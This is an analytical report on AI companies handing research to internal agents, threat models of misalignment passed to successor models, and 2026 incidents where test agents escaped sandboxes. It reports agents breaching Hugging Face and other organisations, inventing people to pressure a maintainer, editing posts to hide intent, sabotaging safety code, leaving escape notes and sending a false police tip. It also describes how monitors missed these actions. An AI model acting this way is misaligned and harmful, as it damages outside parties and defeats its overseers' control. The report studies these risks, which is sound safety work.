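Pistillo and colleagues use the word "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate their research and development to internal agents. They divide it into three components:

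- doing the work, such as writing code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the reward signal (the scores that steer a model during training)
- reviewing the work of other agents
- making decisions, such as which experiments to run and whether to deploy a model

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Agents also do most of the reviewing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. Since the system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read about one transcript in every one to two million.

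Companies have delegated decision-making less than any other component, and people still set the broad research directions. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to choose the direction. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which each participant worked with an agent that had a secret instruction to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that a person can make the final decision without having much influence over it.

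Anthropic tracks its own progress on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. (KSL.com reported the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously.

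These percentages are a poor guide to how much influence Claude has over its successor's goals. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with one that designs new models and works on their alignment. The first could do a lot of work without affecting the next model's goals. A developer might keep control of those goals while delegating 90% of its research, but lose control by delegating only 5% if that included the reward signal and the safety tests.

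Companies also have a growing incentive to delegate the rest. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speed-up)

If agents do 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, the whole process runs about 9 times as fast. If they do 99% of it, the process runs about 50 times as fast. As agents do more of the work, each remaining human task takes up a larger share of the total time, and those tasks are likely to include the approvals that protect against a misaligned agent.

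### How an internal fault could grow

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues describe two threat scenarios that could begin inside a company. In one, people lose control of an AI system that is automating research. In the other, a small group uses such a system to gain power over everyone else.

In the loss-of-control scenario, research might speed up so much that nobody could examine each new model properly. The system doing the research might also be scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One example is a system told broadly to improve AI research. It does well, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. It then treats ethics reviews and changes of instruction as obstacles. If training rewards it for results it got by avoiding them, it becomes more likely to avoid them again, and it may eventually seek power for its own sake.

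Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a short calculation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They write it as

E(t) = E₀ × k^t

where E₀ is the starting efficiency, t is the time in years and k is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. They take k to be 3 without AI's help and suppose that an internal system raises it to 9. Since 9 to the power of one half is 3, a year's progress then takes six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it makes progress twice as fast. A true tripling of speed would raise k to 27 and cut the year to four months.

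In the power-grab scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to the AI system and use it to influence politics or stage a coup. This shows how a system with perhaps a dozen users could affect a whole country if those users were powerful enough. But the system may do exactly what its users want, so this is misuse and doesn't show that a misaligned system could do the same.

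Pistillo and colleagues extend the loss-of-control scenario over several generations. In what they call a "misalignment cycle", a misaligned agent influences its successor's training and undermines the tests that might reveal the problem. The successor, also misaligned and more capable, then builds another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has similarly warned that occasional faults could build up as models build models, becoming more common and harder to understand until people could no longer control them.

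Pistillo and colleagues argued for the cycle but did not test it. Whether misalignment compounds depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks. If each generation passes on 80% of that tendency, the rate falls to about 0.3% after five generations. If each generation instead increases the tendency by 20%, the rate rises to about 2.5%. Real misalignment is harder to express as one number, but a flaw has to survive each round of training nearly intact to become a lasting danger. Even a weakened flaw could do more damage in a successor that is much more capable or has far more users.

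### The Agent-4 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, makes the argument through a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models that help with its research. Its most advanced model, Agent-4, runs only inside the company, in hundreds of thousands of copies that work much faster than people.

Agent-4's training has rewarded research success more reliably than honesty. It pursues that success and treats the company's other rules as constraints. OpenBrain asks it to build Agent-5 and make sure it follows the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

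After the staff find evidence that something is wrong, the story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead to a Chinese rival. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government, and OpenBrain later releases it to the public. AI systems eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been deceptive, shuts it down and builds safer models that are easier to understand.

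The story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that it would work. It depends on Agent-4 giving another model a chosen goal, which Agent-4's human developers had failed to do with Agent-4 itself. An AI system that was better than people at alignment research might manage it, but one using today's methods might produce a successor whose goals suited neither its developers nor itself. A misaligned model that understood this risk could have a reason not to build a successor.

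Agent-4 also developed its disloyalty in its own training, rather than inheriting it from Agent-3, and then deliberately tried to pass it on. So the danger in the story requires only one successful transfer, rather than a flaw that survives many generations. The two endings differ because of a decision by the people in charge, who had a warning while Agent-4 was still confined to the company.

### Whether new training removes the fault

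*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence of unintended inheritance. They gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and asked it to write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number sequence and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the sequences never mentioned owls.

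The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A developer checking the remaining numbers for harmful content would have found nothing to remove, but the model trained on them still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

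The effect appeared when both models started from the same or nearly the same weights, and generally disappeared when they came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models share their starting weights, one small enough training step on the first model's output cannot move the second model further from the first, whatever the output is about. The proof doesn't cover a model that starts from new random weights.

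This kind of inheritance may therefore affect developers that make several versions from the same base model, but not those that train a successor from scratch. The experiments also used training data from a single source, while a real successor learns from an enormous mixture of data and then goes through further training, which could dilute or remove the trait.

Other experiments from 2025 give mixed evidence about that further training. OpenAI researchers made a model misaligned by training it on bad examples, then restored its good behaviour with only a few hundred benign ones, which suggests that some misalignment is easy to reverse. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had less success with a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises. Learning to cheat led to wider misalignment, and when they asked the model to work on code for safety research, it tried to weaken the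 code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

An internal research model spends much of its time working as an agent, so the second result is closer to case A. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught their model ways to cheat and chosen exercises where cheating was possible. They also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated but developed much less of the wider misalignment.

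Training can remove a fault more reliably if the developer knows about it. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. This supports the claim that a flawed successor could pass its tests, but it does not show that an earlier model could have introduced the flaw.

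A model might also try to influence its successors without changing their training. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. Such notes could cause harm only if a later model found them and was willing to act on them.

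Together, the experiments make it plausible that models inherit some flaws from earlier ones, especially when the models are closely related. None tracked a flaw through several full generations, each with its own training and tests, and none showed an internal model secretly choosing its successor's goals. There is some evidence for each step from a misaligned AI researcher to a misaligned public product, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.

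### How fast the generations follow one another

Faster progress would leave less time to examine each model before it helped build the next. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found that AI had doubled its rate of progress for a sustained period. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

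After eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that the company had not released. Outsiders who looked only at public models would have missed part of the change.

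METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% of the additional 0.9 came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. These central figures fall short of a doubling due to AI, so they are compatible with Anthropic's September finding. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide a range to settle whether AI doubled the pace.

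Anthropic's later statements moved closer to METR's view. In a filing to investors on 2 November, it said it might soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his response, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

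The estimate has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The benchmark index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

Employees' own impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, they said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, finding that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about the risk from automated research because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

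METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is good evidence against the claim that AI systems already control the development of their successors, but weaker evidence against the danger that those successors will inherit faults. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. A fault in training data could pass to the next model whether the company took six months or two years to build it, although the longer period would give people more time to find the fault.

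### Delay and drift without intent

Control over later systems could also weaken when no model has a hidden goal. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to coding agents inside an AI company. These methods are for finding accidents that arise from how people, rules and machines interact, even if each part works as designed.

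Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical company from public documents and assumed it had reasonable safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human code review. They defined loss of control as the point when people could no longer reliably check, reverse or stop changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm.

One of their hazards is that the right intervention comes too late. The safety team may recognise that it should stop an agent but wait for approval, or a warning may sit in a queue. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large number of warnings would make the delay worse. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 warnings would take almost two years to clear, although a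 company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

Other hazards develop slowly through ordinary work. Staff grant exceptions to access rules because the rules delay a project. They remove alerts that have never caught anything. Code changes increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be sensible, but they all reduce protection, so a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the others.

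Replacing the company's internal agents with a more capable model can immediately weaken its safeguards, because the monitors may still be set up for the old model's behaviour. In the invented company, staff might finish adjusting the monitors a month after installing the second model. During that month, the new model could already be working on a third model.

Agents also affect their successors through the code they leave behind. Carlucci and colleagues call this "codebase saturation". A company adds an agent's code, tests and documentation to its shared codebase, and later agents consult them in their own work. If the first agent consistently overlooks a certain kind of error, the tests it writes may overlook it too. Over time, the company comes to judge new work partly by that agent's habits.

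This kind of inheritance does not require two models to share weights. A successor trained from scratch would still use the old code and pass the old tests. Shutting down the first model would leave the code and tests in place, so the developer would have to look for faults in work that people may have barely read before accepting it.

Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occur in practice. They had no operational data, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They used language models to suggest some of the hazards, then reviewed the suggestions themselves and discarded two patterns that were unrealistic or were just ordinary software problems. A company could test the remaining patterns with records it already has, such as the age of its access exceptions, the time between a warning and a response, and the number of code changes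 each reviewer has to check.

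## Compare the judgment with the incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies or a government institute were testing got into real organisations' computers without permission. Outsiders could not use most of these agents, at least in the form being tested. The incidents are therefore evidence of whether, and how badly, a system with almost no users can harm other people. They provide little evidence about takeover, because no agent attempted one.

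The agents got their access in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that the company had tried to seal. A testing contractor mistakenly left an internet connection open to models from four developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately let its agents go online.

### Agents that broke out

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some safeguards to see their full ability and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. METR, which investigated independently, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol running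 without the protections customers get.

The agents were trying to do well in their tests and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

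Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. It connected the two events the next day and began to contain the agents.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were earlier chances to intervene. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, and an internal team noticed. In late June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the breakout began the next day. The incident response managers had not understood that the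 agents were communicating with one another. As in the Aum Shinrikyo case, nobody followed up the visible failures far enough.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can take access that people have tried to deny them. It partly answers the objection that a system must wait for someone to connect it to the outside world. But these agents were trying to get help with a test, which is a much smaller task than gathering the money, machines and helpers for a takeover.

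### An open connection shared by four developers

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, builds exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, three in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

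- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.
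- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The first two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had also deleted some of its target's records. It disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic did not notice this until August because the first review had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

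Google and Meta used the same contractor. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and that a Meta model broke into another organisation's service. Irregular confirmed that these breaches had the same cause as Anthropic's and some of OpenAI's. The Hugging Face attack was separate, since it began in OpenAI's own research environment. Irregular told the developers in late July, but they disclosed the breaches one at a time over seven weeks.

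Constantin argues that a single faulty test environment points to a problem with how the companies manage suppliers. If four companies had independently lost control of their models, that would instead have been evidence of what the models can do. She is right that the shared cause matters, because four disclosures with the same cause are much weaker evidence of a general pattern than four unrelated ones.

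But the contractor's mistake does not explain everything the models did. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It revised that view after rerunning the models from various points in their transcripts with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

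Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is the milder kind of misalignment that Barak describes, and it was enough to harm outsiders once the connection was open.

### Agents with permission to go online

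AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. The institute gave the agents internet access to learn what they could do with a human attacker's resources, and it also had the developers' security filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Some of these actions were aimed at real people.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

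AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. The activity had gone on for up to three days. A few of the actions had limited effects, but the institute found no resulting harm.

The maintainer's refusal is a real example of the human checks that sceptics rely on. It also shows that an AI system that can change opinions in an experiment may still fail to persuade someone whose job is to inspect its work. Mythos 5 similarly tried several ways to obtain money in Irregular's exercise and failed, although it found a free service instead and completed the attack. Systems like these are willing to look for money and helpers, but so far they are not very good at getting them. A busier maintainer might have approved the code, and AISI warns that several cases were close and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

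### Forms, fees and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed lesser cases, some involving American federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal. One model ran commands on a university's server after a public tool there gave it an error. Another submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed to load. An Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 when it got data from a state agency without paying the fee, so not every case came from a test.

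In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that the public could also use, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It used a form that anyone could fill in, so it didn't need advanced ability or special access. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

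Pistillo and colleagues list further cases from 2026. BBC News reported that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" the Australian government's online portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Other OpenAI agents interfered with American government sites and used a German wiki as a message board. The list dates from mid-November, and its latest dated entry is Anthropic's October disclosure. The lack of later dated entries is weak evidence that the incidents have stopped, because companies discovered some of the earlier ones late. An expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they missed or did not disclose, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

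| Incident | Agents or runs | Who could use the model in that form | What the agents reached | Time before discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI | 41 servers and four private code repositories | 11 days at OpenAI; less at Hugging Face | stolen code, credentials and some internal data |
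| Anthropic's security tests, January to July | 7 runs in four incidents | Anthropic and its contractor | three organisations, and others in the January incident | up to seven months | data copied and deleted; harmful code on 15 systems |
| Google's security tests, May | – | Google and its contractor | three companies' systems | about two months | unauthorised access |
| Meta's security tests, May | – | Meta and its contractor | one outside service | about two months | unauthorised access |
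| AISI's security tests, July | 10 of 122 runs | AISI | a public software project and people connected with it | up to three days | none found |
| Anthropic's October disclosures | – | varied; Haiku 4.5 was public | government sites, a university server and a police tip form | 72 days for the police tip | minimal, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | one agent | OpenAI | an Australian government website | – | unauthorised access |

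### Two rates that measure different things

Anthropic's first review and AISI's report both give a number of runs, so it is tempting to compare them:

- Anthropic: 3 incidents ÷ 141,006 runs = 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000
- AISI: 10 runs with unsanctioned actions ÷ 122 runs = 8.2%, or 1 in 12

Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, so its rate per run is 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate per run is still about 1,900 times as high, but this does not mean that its agents were 1,900 times as dangerous.

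All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic's total of 141,006 runs includes every run in which a model could have obtained access, and in most of them the model presumably did not. If only 73 of those runs had offered a real opportunity, the two rates would be equal.

Containment also differed between the two sets of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Tests inside a working sandbox lower the average, and AISI had no equivalent barrier around its agents' internet use. In both sets, the models ran without the filters that protect the public versions.

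The tasks also differed. AISI gave its agents a hard challenge many times, while Anthropic's total includes many kinds of exercise. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That probably encouraged agents to look for forbidden solutions, although some did so even with correct instructions.

Finally, the investigators counted different events. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic looked for actual break-ins. AISI's 10 runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what others had left online.

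Even within AISI's test, behavior varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

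These rates therefore depend on the test as much as on the model. Suppose the developer in case A gave each of its 30,000 copies one task. At Anthropic's rate, about one run would involve a break-in, and at AISI's rate, about 2,500 runs would involve unsanctioned actions. Neither rate is a usable forecast for copies that spend their time on ordinary research.

### Access mattered more than the number of users

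The incidents show that a system the public can't use can still harm people outside the company that built it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and hit people who weren't passengers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in these tests and had not agreed to take part.

The incidents also suggest that access can matter more than the number of users. A handful of staff and testers were enough for them to happen, as long as their agents could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the contractor had isolated the environments as planned. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, even though the public uses AI models far more than testers do. In case A, the developer would learn more about the immediate danger by finding out which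 of the AI's 30,000 copies can reach outside systems than by counting users.

But public use differs from these tests in more than access. Customers rarely ask a model to break into a network, and the public versions have filters that the tests removed. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The comparison shows that a model with few users can cause harm, but not that adding millions of users would be safe.

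It does strengthen Stix and colleagues' suspicion that internal systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones. The systems in these security tests had weaker safeguards by design. This is reasonable, because developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, but it means the least protected version may be running before the model has any customers.

The harm was small compared with the levels that most of the dispute is about. Nobody is known to have died, and nothing in the published accounts suggests losses near California's threshold of $1 billion. The agents had narrow aims, and several of the incidents came from one misconfigured set of tests. We can't tell from these incidents whether a system with a lasting goal of its own could keep control of what it reached.

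People contained every incident, but this is limited reassurance because they never had to fight an agent for control of a machine. Anthropic's runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work and ended long before anyone knew what had happened. An agent with the goal of staying in a victim's systems would have had months to try. Better monitoring should shorten that time, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

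### Whether this was "bounded loss of control"

Pistillo and colleagues call the cases on their list the first real-world series of "bounded Loss of Control incidents". The label comes from the *Playbook*, which uses it for incidents that cause at least about $1.4 billion in losses.

None of the known damage comes close to the *Playbook*'s boundary for a bounded loss of control, which is a score of 62. If the Hugging Face attack cost $10 million in repairs and staff time, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would score about 47, and the loss would have to be 140 times as large to reach the boundary. Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records looks even less like a bounded loss of control, because it closely resembles the wiped production database that the *Playbook* gives as an example of mere deviation.

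The best defence of the label is that Pistillo and colleagues apply it to events that *could* cause great damage. The agents had administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's machines and might have done far more damage if they had been trying to, which is a good reason to investigate the attack as a near miss. But classifying incidents by what could have happened removes most of the difference between the two degrees, because almost any agent with wide permissions could have done something worse than it did.

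Pistillo and colleagues also define loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people temporarily or permanently no longer control a system and its effects. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, since OpenAI did not know for 11 days what its agents were doing. By the *Playbook*'s measures, the attack was still a deviation. It was hard to notice, but OpenAI began containing the agents the same day it understood what was happening.

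## Estimate how harm grows with the number of copies

Although access can matter more than the number of users, the number of copies still affects how much harm a system does, and the size of the effect depends on how the copies fail. Public release would give the invented model 100 times as many copies. This might not even double the harm if the copies fail independently, but it could multiply the harm by 100 if a shared trigger makes them all fail together. Release could also allow a disaster that the internal copies could not cause, because some harms happen only when enough copies act at once.

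### Independent faults

Suppose each copy occasionally does something harmful, at random and regardless of what the others do. Four numbers determine how many harmful acts take place before people stop the system:

- N, the number of copies
- r, the number of harmful acts each copy commits per day
- d, the chance that someone notices a particular act and responds to it
- R, the number of days it then takes to stop every copy

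If people notice one act in ten, an average of ten acts take place up to and including the first that anyone notices. In general, this average is 1/d. The copies then run for another R days and commit N·r acts a day between them, which gives

expected harmful acts ≈ 1/d + N·r·R

With N copies, the average wait before someone notices a harmful act is 1/(N·r·d) days. Suppose each copy commits one harmful act per million days (r = 10^-6), people notice a tenth of these acts (d = 0.1), and stopping the system takes two days (R = 2).

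| | Case A: internal only | Case B: internal and public |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Harmful acts per day | 0.03 | 3 |
| Average wait before someone notices | 333 days | 3 days |
| Acts up to that point | 10 | 10 |
| Acts while people stop the system | 0.06 | 6 |
| Total | about 10 | about 16 |

Case B has 100 times as many copies but only 1.6 times as many harmful acts, because people discover the fault 100 times sooner. The delay in stopping the system would cause more than half of the harm only with over 5 million copies. These are averages, and the actual number of harmful acts depends greatly on luck. In both cases, there is about a 12% chance that the first 20 acts all go unnoticed.

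In case A, the total leaves out the risk that the developer uses the faulty model to build its successor during the 333-day wait.

The two cases may also differ in how often people notice harmful acts and how quickly they can stop the model. Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that closed deployments give more opportunities for silent failures than a setting with millions of users and independent scrutiny. If the staff in case A noticed only one act in a hundred, the expected number of acts would rise to 100, and discovery would take about nine years. In case B, customers who rely on the model might make it harder to stop. If stopping it took 30 days, the expected number of acts would also be 100.

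The formula treats every act as equally harmful and assumes that people will stop every copy after one discovery. OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because a team there noticed agents reaching the internet in May, but the security tests continued.

More seriously, the formula assumes a steady rate of harmful acts. A misaligned system might behave well until it expected a harmful act to succeed. People would see no harmful acts, estimate r as zero and predict no harm until the system acted. If 3 million copies ran for a year without a known incident, they would accumulate more than a billion copy-days of good behaviour. That record would be strong evidence that random faults were rare, but it would do little to rule out a system that was waiting for an opportunity.

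### A shared trigger

The shared trigger for a correlated failure could be a date, a faulty update or a passage of text that many copies read. The number of harmful acts is then

harmful acts = N × share of copies that meet the trigger and respond to it

This would be at most 30,000 acts in case A and 3 million in case B, perhaps within minutes. Early discovery would no longer limit the harm in case B, because there would be no earlier acts to discover and the event could be over before anyone responded.

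The real number would probably be lower. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, so copies of one model can behave differently on the same challenge. If a fifth of the copies in case B responded, there would be 600,000 harmful acts. The harm might still be less than 100 times that of case A, because most of the additional copies have narrower permissions than the internal ones.

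A developer can reduce the danger from a faulty update by sending it to a few copies first. If the developer started with 1% of the copies in case B, the fault would reach 30,000 copies, as many as in case A. This precaution would not protect against a trigger already in the weights, such as a date.

### Harm that needs many copies at once

Some systems can absorb small failures but collapse under a large one. Suppose that copies of the model manage the heating in large buildings, and each can switch 50 kilowatts on or off. The electricity grid can cope with a sudden change of up to 3 gigawatts. About 60,000 copies would have to switch together to exceed that limit. The 30,000 copies in case A would be too few even if they all managed buildings. In case B, 60,000 copies are only 2% of the total.

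Whether the copies fail together matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 100,000 copies manage buildings and each switches the heating wrongly on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, about 100 copies fail on a typical day and shift 5 megawatts, which the grid operator would hardly notice. If all the faults have the same cause, no copies fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day they all fail and shift 5 gigawatts at once. The average copy is equally reliable in both cases, so testing copies one at a time could not show which case applies.

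A misaligned system that understood the limit would have a reason to wait until enough customers had adopted it. But it would not need many copies if a single one controlled a large power station's connection to the grid.

### Whether different models fail together

If each customer in case B switched to a different company's model, a fault in one model might affect fewer people. This would help only if the models failed on different occasions.

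*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. The paper showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even without an unexpected shock. People had usually assumed that it would improve decisions in normal times and make them worse only after such a shock.

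Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. If that firm made its own ranking instead, it might correct a mistake in the algorithm's. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

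The proof shows that this can happen, but not that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Slightly worse hiring is also much less harmful than a catastrophe. The danger from a misaligned system is more like the sudden shock in the older worry.

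*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For another 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

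Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% would have got none.

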